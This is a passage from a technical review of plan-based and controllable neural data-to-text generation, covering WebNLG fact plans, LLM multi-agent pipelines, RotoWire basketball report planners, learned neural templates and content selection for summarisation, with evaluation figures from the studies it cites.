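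Finally, a network of the kind used for machine translation turns the selected plan into text, one sentence at a time. It copies names from the plan instead of generating them. Because it processes each sentence plan separately, it cannot merge or swap sentences. It also lacks the context needed to choose pronouns, so it keeps repeating full names.

The researchers compared this system with their own strong single network, which could also copy names and tracked which facts it had covered. This comparison is fairer than the one between the two GRU systems, since neither system had to generate names from scratch. The BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 47.4 for the planned texts and 46.5 for the single network, and crowd workers found the two equally fluent. The systems differed in how well they conveyed the facts, which Moryossef, the first author, checked in the texts for 139 inputs containing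 440 facts. The table below gives the results, along with those of two later versions from *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*, which add a check on the output.

| Out of 440 facts | Single network | With a plan | Plan and output check | Faster planner and output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 360 | 417 | 426 | 405 |
| Omitted | 41 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
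| Stated wrongly | 39 | 17 | 14 | 30 |
| Attached to a wrong pronoun or short name | – | – | 0 | 3 |
| Extra: repeated or invented facts | 29 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In the original comparison, Moryossef judged the texts in shuffled order without being told which system had produced each one. The blinding was probably weak, because the planned texts never used pronouns and would have been easy to recognise. But deciding whether a text mentions a birth date takes little subjective judgement, and the researchers published the judgements for others to check, so personal bias is unlikely to explain the difference between 41 omissions and 6.

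One input gives seven facts about the astronaut William Anders. The single network wrote a pleasant chronological account, from his birth to his retirement, but left out his time in space and his work as a fighter pilot. The planned text included all seven facts, but it put his birth last, after his retirement, and garbled the date as "october October 17th". The planner chose this poor order, and a user could correct it by moving the third sentence plan to the top. The new order would be certain to appear in the text because the network handles each sentence separately. Nobody could repair the single network's omissions in a comparable way, since its input already contained both missing facts.

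### Whether the text follows the plan

Changing a plan is useful only if the wording network also follows it within each sentence. Moryossef and colleagues tested this with the best plan for each input and with plans sampled at random from the top 1% and top 10%. They counted how many sentences contained all the planned entities and, of those, how many kept them in the planned order.

| Plans tested | Contains all entities, seen domains | Contains all entities, unseen domains | Keeps the order when all are there |
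|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 98.9% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Top 1% | 95.9% | 45.3% | 99.9% (seen), 100% (unseen) |
| Top 10% | 93.6% | 41.3% | 100% |

The impressive figures in the last column exclude every sentence that lost an entity. On an unseen domain, a user who picked a plan from the top 10% would get a sentence with every entity in the right place only about two times in five. Plans outside the top 10% might well do worse, and users with a special purpose are more likely than most to want an unusual plan.

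The test also doesn't check relations. The researchers print 25 texts that their system wrote from different plans for the same four facts about Anders, and several contain the clause "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders". The clause follows the plan in putting Apollo 8 before Anders, but it is nonsense because it reverses the relation between them. The network learned to order names as instructed more reliably than it learned to reword a relation to fit that order.

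Castro Ferreira and colleagues used a broader measure, reading 75 texts to check whether they kept the decisions of the earlier stages. About 80% of the texts from their neural staged systems did. Their wording network receives all the facts at once, already ordered and divided, so it has more freedom to depart from that plan.

*Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* added its output check in response to such failures. The network generates five versions of each sentence, and a program looks for one whose entities match the plan exactly. It finds one 99.82% of the time on seen domains and 72.3% of the time on unseen domains, where generating only one version gives a match 58.06% of the time. Because the check compares only the entities, omissions and additions disappeared from the 440 facts but 14 wrong statements remained.

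When none of the five versions matches, the system tries a different plan. This is sensible if only the correctness of the text matters. But if a user had chosen the plan, the system would replace that choice without notifying them, and on unseen domains this could happen with more than a quarter of sentences. A system meant for user control would have to report the failure instead.

The same work replaced the exhaustive list with a small neural network that builds a plan one step at a time, choosing only from unused facts. Planning a text from seven facts took 0.0025 seconds instead of 250, and the plans remained faithful to the input. The speed helps someone who wants to adjust a plan and look at the result, but the faster version made about twice as many wrong statements as the slow one.

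Neither study tested its system with users. Moryossef and colleagues suggested that people could limit the number of sentences, choose which entity to focus on or write a whole plan themselves, but left all of this for later work. Their experiments show that a different plan produces a different text, but not whether a person with something particular to say could find, or would want to find, the right plan among 9,460.

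### Staged and direct generation with large language models

With large language models, the quality gap on this kind of data has mostly closed. Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* They built every stage of their staged system from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One copy of the model orders the facts, another groups them into sentences and paragraphs, and a third writes the text. Other copies check each result and can send it back with comments, for up to three attempts per stage. They compared this system with a single prompt that gave GPT-4.1 the facts and five examples.

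Three of the researchers rated 100 texts from each system for fluency, grammar, omissions and additions, again without knowing the source. On a scale of 1 to 7, the two systems differed by at most 0.02 on each criterion, and none of the differences was significant. All of these ratings were above 6.9, so the test could hardly have shown an advantage for either system. The single prompt had the better BLEU score, at 50.63 against 48.42. GPT-4.1 may have been trained on the WebNLG test set, which has been public for years. Osuji and colleagues suspect that this would help the single prompt more, because a model can reproduce a finished text from its training data more easily than an intermediate plan.

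An older staged system in the same comparison did worse on omissions, with a rating of 6.39. It used Flan-T5, a smaller model, to order and group the facts and GPT-4 to word them. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, examined the same weakness in their hybrid system, which also plans with Flan-T5. They read the intermediate results and found that Flan-T5 had sometimes dropped facts before the wording stage, but they did not count how often. The staged GRU system of 2019 had the same fault. In a sample of 75, 77% of the plans still contained every fact after ordering and 73% after sentence division, as did 67% of the final texts. A neural planning stage can lose information just as a single network can, unless a program guarantees that it won't, but its intermediate results let developers see where the facts were lost.

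To get around the problem of memorised test data, the organisers of the 2024 GEM competition used some true inputs, some counterfactual ones (Lady Gaga, born in 1961) and some about invented people and places. Half the inputs came from a new collection outside WebNLG. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings. The averages below cover all the English data, and higher scores are better in every column.

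| System | Design | No omissions | No additions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules, retrieval and the language model Mixtral | 5.89 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules, then Mistral-7B in two steps | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.78 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | One fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.75 |
| OSU CompLing | One fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.73 | 4.56 | 5.23 |
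| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small T5 | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.07 |

Systems with more than one component came both first and last, so the number of components alone is a poor guide to rank. Size matters more, and the organisers observe that systems using more resources usually ranked higher. The most informative comparison is between DipInfo-UniTo and DCU-NLG-PBN, because both rely on the same small language model. The one that applies rules before the model was significantly better on omissions and additions and no different in fluency. This small difference may be what is left of the old advantage of staged systems.

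The two systems with the lowest fluency scores both depend on handwritten grammars, but DCU-NLG-Small then paraphrases the result with a neural network. It scored about half a point higher than RDFpyrealb for fluency and more than a point lower for avoiding omissions. A careful early stage is of little use if a later one can rewrite its output. Only RDFpyrealb kept nearly all its scores when the facts were false or invented, as one would expect of a program with no stored information about the real Lady Gaga. Writing such a program by hand takes a lot of work, though in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) language models write one.

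The ratings also need some caution. On factual WebNLG inputs, the raters gave the human-written texts 5.14 for omissions and RDFpyrealb 5.74. The organisers suspect that how natural the phrasing is affects how people judge accuracy, and the gap between DipInfo-UniTo and DCU-NLG-PBN is smaller than this 0.60-point difference.

More recent models leave out very little even without a plan. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) gave four of them three examples each and turned their reasoning off or set it to a minimum, so that they produced the text more or less directly. The study compared the results with those of two networks trained on the data, one of them a large T5. The T5 network had the best BLEU score on the original WebNLG test set, but two other language models, acting as judges, found far more factual errors in its texts.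 The stricter judge found at least one error in 17.5% of them, against 4.5% for the prompted model Gemma 4. The share of T5 texts with errors also rose with the length of the input, from 8% for one or two facts to 26% for four or more.

Priyanka and colleagues then checked 110 pairs of texts by hand, each with one text from T5 and one from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. T5 omitted at least one fact in 11 texts, and Nemotron did so in one. Omissions were the biggest problem that explicit planning solved in 2019, but a prompted model now rarely omits facts when the input contains up to seven.

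Nemotron's only faithfulness errors were plausible details that the data did not support, which appeared in nine of its 110 texts. T5 had errors in 14 texts, mostly contradictions and garbled names, but the difference between 9 and 14 is not significant. The judges missed nearly all the unsupported details in this sample. Elsewhere they caught some that came from wording a relation too loosely, such as "plays for" where the data gave only "club", or "county seat" where it gave "largest city".

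A plan that fixes order and sentence division would not prevent such errors. It would pass the relation "club" to the wording stage in the right position, but the language model could still write "plays for". A check on the names would not catch this. Controlling word choice could help, because a developer can approve one phrase for each relation, as in the pipeline for John's facts. Neural staged systems tend to leave this choice to the network.

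### Plans that the writing model can overrule

Osuji and colleagues built their stages for transparency and control as well as quality. The ordering stage produces a readable list of facts, and the next stage adds markers around each sentence and paragraph. A person could stop the process there, put John's birthplace first and ask for two sentences.

The instructions for the writing stage then tell the model to "feel free to merge information" from separate planned sentences when that would make the text richer. The coordinating model is also told to give each stage the full original input along with the plan. A final step may then polish the wording again. John's two planned sentences could easily come out as one, and no part of the system would treat this as a mistake. The researchers evaluated the finished texts but did not test what happens when someone edits a plan.

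These freedoms probably help the text read well, and its fluency ratings were close to perfect. They also remove the guarantee that made the 2019 plans worth editing. A developer could restore it by calling the language model once for each planned sentence and giving it only that sentence's facts, as Moryossef and colleagues did with their translation network. The system would then need another way to determine when "He" can replace "John".

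## Basketball reports: deciding what to say from hundreds of statistics

A basketball game produces far more facts than a report can hold, so most of the work of writing one is choosing which facts to include. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) studies that choice using about 4,900 professionally written reports from RotoWire, a publisher of game recaps, each paired with the game's statistics. The reports average 337 words, and the statistics average 628 records per game. Each record has a name, a type of statistic and a value, such as "Isaiah Thomas, points, 23".

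### Measuring the choice of content

BLEU rewards similar wording, so it is a poor measure of whether a report chose the right facts. Wiseman and colleagues therefore trained an information extraction program, which finds names and numbers in the same sentence and predicts which statistic connects them. They ran it on both the generated and the human-written reports, then compared the facts it extracted.

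Suppose a human report gives the Celtics' 105 points, the Pacers' 99, Thomas's 23 points, his 5 assists and Kelly Olynyk's 16 points, in that order. A system's report gives the Celtics' 105 points, Thomas's 23 points, the Pacers' 99 and Olynyk's 6 rebounds, then wrongly credits Thomas with 6 assists.

| Measure | How it works | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (relation generation) | Share of the system's facts that match the tables | 4 of 5, or 80% |
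| Selection precision | Share of the system's facts that are also in the human report | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Selection recall | Share of the human report's facts that the system also gives | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Order | 100% minus the edits needed to turn one list into the other, as a share of its length | One swap and two replacements, or 40% |

The last three measures compare each generated report with a single human one. Another good journalist might choose different facts, so a low selection score doesn't necessarily mean a bad report. The extraction program also makes mistakes. When Wiseman and colleagues ran it on the human reports, it marked only 92% of the facts as correct.

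### Single networks against a template

Wiseman and colleagues trained several encoder-decoders that could copy numbers from the tables. For comparison, they wrote a simple template program that fills in one sentence about the result, one for each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence about the teams' next games.

The best network got 71.8% of its facts right on the test set, while the template got 99.3%. The network covered 27% of the facts in the human reports and the template covered 65%, partly because the template stated about four times as many facts as the network. Yet the network had the higher BLEU score, 14.5 compared with 6.8 for the template.

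One of the network's reports opens with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, it describes the Rockets as out-rebounding the Rockets 49–49, which secures them the victory "in front of their home crowd". It also names James Harden, a Houston player, as one of Utah's leaders. A developer can make the template cover four players instead of six by changing one number in the program, but the network has no such setting, and nobody could find the point at which it selected Harden.

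Invented statements come partly from the training data. Human reporters mention injuries, winning streaks and upcoming opponents, which are often missing from the tables. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) identifies this unsupported content as a major cause, since a network trained on such reports learns to produce claims that its input cannot support. The paper also introduced RotoWire-FG, a cleaned and enlarged collection.

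### A plan made of records

*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) added a planning stage to this kind of network. The network first turns each record into a vector. A gate then multiplies each number in that vector by a value between 0 and 1, which depends on the other records in the table. If a player scored heavily, for example, the gate can keep more of his rebounding record. The gate weakens some records more than others but doesn't remove any.

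The actual choice happens in a pointer network, which builds the plan one record at a time. At step *k* it holds a vector *h*ₖ that sums up the records chosen so far, and it scores every record *j* in the table:

*P*(*z*ₖ = *j*) ∝ exp(*h*ₖᵀ *W* *r*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the *k*th entry in the plan, *r*ⱼ is the gated vector for record *j*, and *W* is a table of numbers learned in training. The calculation is almost the same as attention, except that the pointer network picks one record and uses it as the input for the next step instead of blending the records.

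The result is a list that a person can read. For a game between Boston and Indiana, the plan starts with the teams' names and scores, followed by Indiana's shooting percentages and Boston's wins and losses. It then lists Thomas's 23 points, 5 assists and 4 baskets from 13 shots before turning to Olynyk. A second encoder-decoder writes the report from this plan. It attends only to the records in the plan and can copy their values directly.

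RotoWire doesn't include content plans to train on. Puduppully and colleagues created them without any hand labeling by running the extraction program on the human-written reports and keeping the facts in the order they appeared. The program's predictions were 94% accurate, but it found only about 80% of the facts, so the training plans have gaps.

Training makes both the extracted plan *z* and the human report *y* more probable, given the table *x*:

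maximise log *p*(*z* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

During training, the writing network receives the extracted plan instead of one the planner has just chosen, so no gradient has to pass back through the planner's hard choices. The two parts share the vectors for the records, and errors from both adjust those vectors. The researchers call this end-to-end training, although strictly it isn't, because the planner has its own labels. But the parts do train together, and the system still produces a readable plan. Joint training therefore doesn't by itself remove the plan, and Gehrmann's objection applies to networks that have none.

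The gate alone raised correctness on the development set from 75.1% to 80.6%, the plan alone raised it to 84.9%, and the two together raised it to 87.5%. Selection recall rose from 33% to 51%.

### What happens when the plan comes from outside

Puduppully and colleagues also gave the writing network the plans extracted from the human reports instead of the planner's own. This was the closest any basketball planning study came to testing a plan supplied by a person.

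| Development set | Planner's own plan | Plan from the human report |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| Selection precision | 33.5% | 88.5% |
| Selection recall | 51.2% | 85.8% |
| Order | 18.6% | 78.5% |
| BLEU | 16.2 | 24.1 |

The text clearly followed the new plan. The figures are somewhat too high, because the same extraction program produced the plans and scored the results, so a fact it missed in the human report would be missing from both. The plans also resembled those in the training data, so results might be worse for someone who wants an unusual report.

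A better plan improved the network's choice of facts but hardly changed their accuracy, and about one in ten was still wrong. When the network used its own plans, more than 93% of the planned facts appeared in the text, but up to 15% of the facts in the text were not in the plan.

The extraction program also overlooks many errors, since it checks only statements that link a name to a value. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid people who followed basketball to check every statement in 21 reports, seven each from Wiseman's network, the record planner and a later network without a plan. They found 418 errors, or about 20 in a report of 289 words. Nearly half were wrong numbers and a quarter were wrong names. Others were poorly chosen words, such as "strong" for a half in which the team played badly. An editor would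 have to check almost every sentence, which removes much of the benefit of choosing the content in advance.

### A plan made of paragraph topics

Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, used a coarser plan in which each entry is the topic of a paragraph, usually one player or a pair of players, sometimes with their teams. A program lists the possible topics, and a pointer network selects and orders them. The plan for the Boston and Indiana game might be "Celtics and Pacers; Thomas; Olynyk". For each topic, the writing network receives all the statistics for those players or teams, so the network, rather than the plan, determines which of Thomas's statistics to mention.

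The researchers again derived the training plans from the human reports, this time mostly by matching names. The RotoWire reports had no paragraph breaks, so a program reconstructed them by grouping neighbouring sentences about the same players. The researchers trained the planner and the writing network separately.

In 2022 the planning and writing came back together. Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, built a system that chooses one topic, writes that paragraph and then chooses the next topic in the light of the text so far:

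*p*(*y*, *z* | *x*) = Πₜ *p*(*z*ₜ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁, *z*₁…*z*ₜ₋₁, *x*) × *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁, *z*₁…*z*ₜ, *x*)

Here *z*ₜ, a discrete latent variable, is the topic of paragraph *t*, and *y*ₜ is the paragraph's text. During training, a helper network estimates the topic of each human-written paragraph. It makes a nearly hard choice with Gumbel-Softmax, a low-temperature softmax with random noise added to the scores. Training can therefore use the error in the text to adjust the choice of topic, which was impossible in the 2018 system. But the researchers still needed the extracted plans as extra labels, which they call essential for stable training.

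They also rescored the earlier systems in one consistent way. Many published scores are not comparable because researchers had corrected the extraction program since 2017 and begun to count repeated facts. The table below adds a 2019 network by Puduppully, Dong and Lapata that keeps track of each player and team as it generates text but has no planning step. The last two columns come from a separate program that detects errors.

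| System | Correctness | Selection precision | Selection recall | Order | Wrong numbers per report | Wrong names per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.9% | 27.1% | 57.7% | 13.1% | 0.08 | 3.05 |
| Single network | 82.6% | 19.8% | 33.8% | 12.0% | 8.11 | 8.29 |
| Network that tracks players | 91.7% | 34.7% | 48.5% | 16.6% | 5.89 | 7.24 |
| Plan of records (2018) | 87.6% | 28.0% | 51.1% | 15.8% | 7.89 | 7.76 |
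| Plan of paragraph topics (2021) | 97.6% | 34.1% | 57.8% | 17.7% | 2.57 | 4.60 |
| Topics chosen while writing (2022) | 97.6% | 30.6% | 57.4% | 16.7% | 2.70 | 6.56 |

All three planners beat the single network, but the record planner made nearly as many number and name errors. It also did worse than the player-tracking network on most measures. A plan was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a more accurate report. The paragraph planners were much more accurate, but that doesn't prove that coarse plans are better than detailed ones, since the 2021 system also presented the statistics to the network differently. To isolate the effect of the plan, Puduppully and Lapata trained their writing network without one, giving it the teams and the four best players in a fixed order. Correctness dropped to 81.3%.

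In the 2022 study, people who checked sentences against the game statistics found 0.91 contradictions per sentence for the single network, 0.27 for the 2021 planner and 0.17 for the 2022 planner. Neither planner differed significantly from human reports, which had 0.07. These counts exclude claims that the statistics neither support nor contradict, such as an invented opponent for the next game. Most of the name errors in the table were unsupported claims like this. Even the template makes them, because its closing sentence always names the same two opponents.

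The 2022 study also compared training the planner and the writing network jointly with training them separately. Correctness was 97.6% with joint training and 97.5% with separate training, and the selection and order scores differed by less than four points. On these reports, joint training made very little difference to the text, and both versions had a readable plan. The main benefit of the 2022 design was needing less data. With a tenth of the training reports, it reached 92.1% correctness, compared with 47.1% for the 2021 planner.

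### The level of detail decides what a person can change

A person can change only the decisions that the plan records. The Boston and Indiana report shows the difference.

| Desired change | Plan of records | Plan of paragraph topics |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss Olynyk before Thomas | Move all five of Olynyk's entries | Swap two topics |
| Leave out Thomas's assists but keep his points | Delete one entry | No entry to delete |
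| Put Thomas and Olynyk in one paragraph | Not possible, as the plan has no paragraph breaks | Replace two topics with the pair |
| Open with the two teams' injuries | Not possible, as the tables don't include them | Not possible, for the same reason |

Someone using paragraph topics could still remove the assists from the statistics that the writing network receives. But that means editing the input, and the network was trained only on complete statistics. The detailed plan gives finer control but takes more work to edit. The excerpt for Boston and Indiana covers only part of the report, yet it has 21 entries, some of them only a player's first name.

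The coarser plan is easier to follow. When Puduppully and Lapata worked backwards from their generated reports to the topics, the result matched the original plan with scores above 98% for both selection and order, compared with a score above 84% for the record planner's order. But a less detailed plan is also easier to satisfy, and many of the remaining errors are in details it doesn't specify. One report from the 2021 system said the Lakers made 30% of their three-point shots when they made 24%. The researchers suspect that the network treated 24% as implausibly low and copied the other team's 30%. The plan specified only that the paragraph was about the two teams.

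Choosing topics during writing also changes when a person could step in. The 2021 planner finishes its list before writing begins, so an editor could rearrange the whole report at once. With the 2022 system, an editor could read each paragraph and pick the next topic, but would not know in advance which topics the system would choose.

In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) kept the 2018 system's list of records but let the network reweight the entries before every word. Raters usually preferred the new reports to those of the 2018 system. A person could still read and edit the list, but not the weights that determine how the network uses it, so an edit might have less effect than before.

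None of these studies asked people to edit a plan. Puduppully and Lapata wrote that users "could" supply their own, for example to get a shorter report or one that concentrates on certain aspects of the game, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence on unusual plans comes from the 2022 study, where replacing the planner's choices with random topics cut correctness from 97.6% to 80.2%. The drop suggests that a strange plan can damage the facts as well as the structure, though no journalist would choose topics at random. Huot, Maynez and colleagues, including Lapata, later built *Text-Blueprint* (2023), a demonstration in which users do edit the plan. It writes summaries in response to a query, and its plan is a list of questions and answers.

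### Language models and the same statistics

Explicit selection also made small pretrained models more accurate on RotoWire-FG. In *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation through a Structured Knowledge Discovery* (2025), three graduate students gave reports on 30 games ratings from 0 to 5. Adding a stage that picks out and organises the relevant statistics raised BART's accuracy rating from 3.37 to 4.03 but lowered its fluency rating from 4.27 to 3.73. T5 showed the same trade-off.

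Larger models can write basketball reports without being trained on them, and changing only the input format can reduce their errors. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to summarise 30 games from a log of every play, then marked 3,312 errors by hand in 180 summaries. When the log was written as ordinary descriptions, the models made 7.05 and 6.04 errors per 100 words, respectively. When the same plays were in JSON, a format that labels every player, action and score, both made about 2.2.

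The older reports that Thomson and Reiter checked had about 6.9 errors per 100 words. The comparison is rough because the input was different and Sundararajan and colleagues also counted unsupported opinions such as "pivotal moment". Even at the better rate, a 400-word summary would contain about nine errors. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably make fewer errors.

*Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a plan still helps, using GPT-4o mini, a small model also from 2024, on RotoWire-FG. Given a plain request and the full tables, the model got 94.1% of its facts right. In the planned version, the model chooses operations, such as selecting certain rows or sorting players by points, and an ordinary program carries them out to produce smaller tables. The model writes a short text about each smaller table, then merges and rewrites these texts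 into a report.

Correctness rose only to 95.1%, and the order score from 27.7% to 31.9%. Selection precision improved from 63% to 75%, but recall fell from 63% to 56%, so the selected facts did not match the human choice much better overall. Human checkers saw a larger difference on a sample of ten games, finding an average of 2.11 contradicted facts when the model reasoned step by step in a single prompt and 0.44 with the planned version, the same as for human reports. The planned version cost about twelve times as much as the plain request, but still less than a cent per report.

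The operations and short texts are readable, and they may give a person more reliable control than GPT-4.1's plans for database facts did, because the merging step receives only the short texts. With GPT-4.1's plans, the writing stage also received the original input. Deleting the short text about Thomas should therefore remove his statistics from the report unless another text also mentions them, but Chiang and colleagues did not test this.

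## Neural generators with built-in choices that a user can set

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018), in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation*, consider a user who wants a restaurant description without the customer rating. The user could remove the rating from the input of an ordinary encoder-decoder, but the researchers warn that other parts of the text might change unexpectedly. With the basketball planners, the user could edit a list instead, but the designers first had to extract example plans from human-written reports. Wiseman and colleagues wanted a network to learn such plans by itself, as discrete latent variables, while it learned to write.

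Alexander Rush, one of Gehrmann's two thesis advisers, also worked on two later systems with built-in choices. One ties each choice to a field in the data, such as the type of food. The other lets a user decide which parts of an article a summariser may copy.

### Templates learned without labels

The 2018 generator builds a text from phrases of up to four words. For each phrase, it picks a numbered state, which works like a type of slot. A small neural decoder then writes a phrase of that type and can copy words from the data. The next state depends on the current one and on which types of fact the input contains. This is a hidden semi-Markov model. It is "hidden" because the states don't appear in the training texts, and "semi-Markov" because one state can last for several words.

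Since nobody has labelled the states, training has to consider all the possibilities. There are 401 ways to divide a ten-word sentence into phrases of up to four words. With 60 possible states, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to divide the sentence and label the phrases. The program adds up the probability of the text over all of them. It works back from the end of the text and fills in a table:

*B*(*t*, *j*) = Σₖ *p*(*k* | *j*, *x*) × Σₗ *p*(*l*) × *p*(next *l* words | *k*, *x*) × *B*(*t* + *l*, *k*)

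Here *B*(*t*, *j*) is the probability of the words after position *t*, given that a phrase in state *j* has just ended there. The next phrase has state *k* and length *l*, and *x* is the input. Each value of *B* reuses values from later in the text, so the ten-word sentence needs fewer than 40,000 terms. This works because the wording of a phrase depends on its own state but not on earlier states. The total also changes smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can train the hard choices without blending them or sampling at random.

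The researchers helped the network in one way, by ruling out any division that would split a phrase from the data, such as "coffee shop".

After training, a program finds the most likely division of each training text and collects the 100 most common sequences of states, which are the templates. The table below shows one template, extracted from a description of The Golden Palace, and the text it produced for another restaurant, Cotto. The table leaves out the states for full stops.

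| State | Training text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The Golden Palace | Cotto |
| 59 | is a | is a |
| 12 | coffee shop | coffee shop |
| 3 | providing | serving |
| 50 | Indian | English |
| 1 | food | food |
| 17 | in the | in the |
| 26 | £20-25 | moderate |
| 16 | price range | price range |
| 8 | It is | It is |
| 25 | located in the | located near |
| 40 | riverside | The Portland Arms |
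| 19 | Its customer rating is | Its customer rating is |
| 23 | high | 3 out of 5 |

A user can pick the template. If they don't, the system tries all 100 and keeps the text with the highest probability. Wiseman and colleagues give the example of the Travellers Rest Beefeater, a riverside restaurant that is rated 3 out of 5 and is near Raja Indian Cuisine. One template describes it as "a 3 star restaurant located near Raja Indian Cuisine". Another calls it "a place to eat located near Raja Indian Cuisine", which omits the rating for an imagined user who doesn't want it mentioned.

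A third template includes state 50, the slot that held "Indian" and "English" in the table above, and produces "a restaurant providing riverside food". The data for the Beefeater don't give a type of food, so the decoder filled the slot with the restaurant's location. In a fourth template with the same slot, the decoder wrote "3 star" food. The user can see the template and the text follows it, but to avoid nonsense the user needs to know which facts each template requires.

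Wiseman and colleagues measured how consistently the states correspond to types of fact. For each state whose words came mostly from the data, they calculated the share of words that came from the state's most common field. The average was 82% on the restaurant data but only 37% on WikiBio, a large collection of biographical tables from Wikipedia and the sentences that go with them. The WikiBio figure is lower partly because that collection has about 1,700 types of fact and the network had at most 135 states, so many states had to cover several types. Some states were still easy to recognise, such as state 101, which covered birth dates, and state 20, which covered occupations.

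A learned state gives people control only if it does what they expect. The templates are easier to interpret than the code words in the image game because a person can guess a state's meaning from the phrases it usually produces, but on the biographies that guess would often be wrong.

### Tying the states to known fields

In *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, Li and Rush (2020) fix the meaning of the states during training. They also use an ordinary decoder, in which each word can depend on all the earlier words and states. This makes the exact sum over states impossible to compute, so they use a second network to estimate each phrase's state from the finished human text. They then train the decoder on random samples from these estimates.

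Without further constraints, the second network could use the states for anything. Li and Rush therefore assign one state to each field in the data and add penalties to the training error. Their program looks for phrases in the human text that match a field's value word for word. If the text begins "Clowns is a coffee shop" and the data give "coffee shop" as the type of venue, the penalties for the venue state might be as follows.

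| Rule | Second network's estimate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase that matches a field should have that field's state | "coffee shop" has the venue state with probability 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A phrase that doesn't match should not have it | "is a" has the venue state with probability 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The state should appear once if the field is in the data | The venue state appears 0.8 times on average | 0.2 |

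Training reduces these penalties together with the error in the text. The rules are soft, so the network can break one if the text makes more sense that way. A stricter version, which labelled every matching phrase in advance, scored 69.4 BLEU on the restaurant validation data, compared with 72.9 for the soft rules. Li and Rush found that the strict labels were often wrong when two fields had the same value. The model scored 69.1 without any rules, and an ordinary encoder-decoder without states scored 70.8.

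The next table compares both kinds of system with encoder-decoders on the test data. The biography score for Li and Rush's basic encoder-decoder comes from an earlier study that used the same design.

| System | States a user could set | BLEU, restaurants | BLEU, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder used as the E2E benchmark | No | 65.9 | – |
| Li and Rush's basic encoder-decoder | No | 66.3 | 43.7 |
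| Best encoder-decoder in Li and Rush's comparison | No | 68.6 | 44.9 |
| Neural templates | Yes | 55.2 | 34.2 |
| Neural templates, each word depending on all earlier words | Yes | 59.8 | 34.8 |
| Posterior control | Yes | 67.1 | 44.7 |

Learned templates lowered scores by between 6 and 11 points on restaurants and about 9 on biographies. Posterior control scored no lower than the basic encoder-decoder and came close to the best systems without states. Built-in choices therefore don't have to make the text worse. But each system chose its own states in these tests, and neither study measured the quality of text generated from states a person had picked, which could well be lower.

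Li and Rush checked whether the states kept their meaning. On the restaurant data, every word written in a field's state matched that field's value, and the states covered every field. These results exclude the family-friendliness field, because texts never express it in the same words as the data. On biographies, 83% of the words matched.

A sentence can be false even when its states have the right meanings. Li and Rush generated texts about Clowns, a coffee shop near Clare Hall, using eight different fixed sequences of states. Most of the texts were fine, but one began "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns". This sentence swaps the two places, but the test above would count both names as correct because they come from the right fields. The sequence probably put the nearby landmark where the decoder usually writes the restaurant's name. Moryossef and colleagues' system made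 the same kind of mistake with Apollo 8 and its crew member.

A more basic limit of the matching rule is that it misses paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price of less than ten dollars, so the training signal is weakest where people use their own words. Another problem is that WikiBio has about 6,000 types of field, by Li and Rush's count. They tried a version that learns which fields should share a state. It scored 44.2, nearly as high as the version with fixed meanings, but a user would again have to find out what each state covers.

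Li and Rush suggested that their states could support tools for human writers. Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues (2021) built *GenNI*, an interactive interface that lets a person and a model with explicit control states write the description of a table together.

### Choosing what a summariser may copy

A news article has no fields to tie states to, so a summariser needs a different kind of choice. *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018), by Gehrmann, Yuntian Deng and Rush, uses a yes-or-no choice for each word in the article, which determines whether the summariser may copy that word.

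Many neural summarisers of the time could either copy a word from the article or generate one from a fixed vocabulary. They wrote fluently but often copied too much. In the researchers' basic model, more than half of the copied words belonged to runs of over ten words, compared with about 10% in human summaries. When summarising an article about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday on the island of Ischia, the basic model copied nearly a whole sentence about the holiday, including her husband's name and profession.

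A separate network, the content selector, estimates how likely each word in an article is to appear in a summary. Its training data needed no hand labelling, because a program aligned human summaries with the articles and marked the words that appeared in both. The summariser can copy only words whose probability is above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

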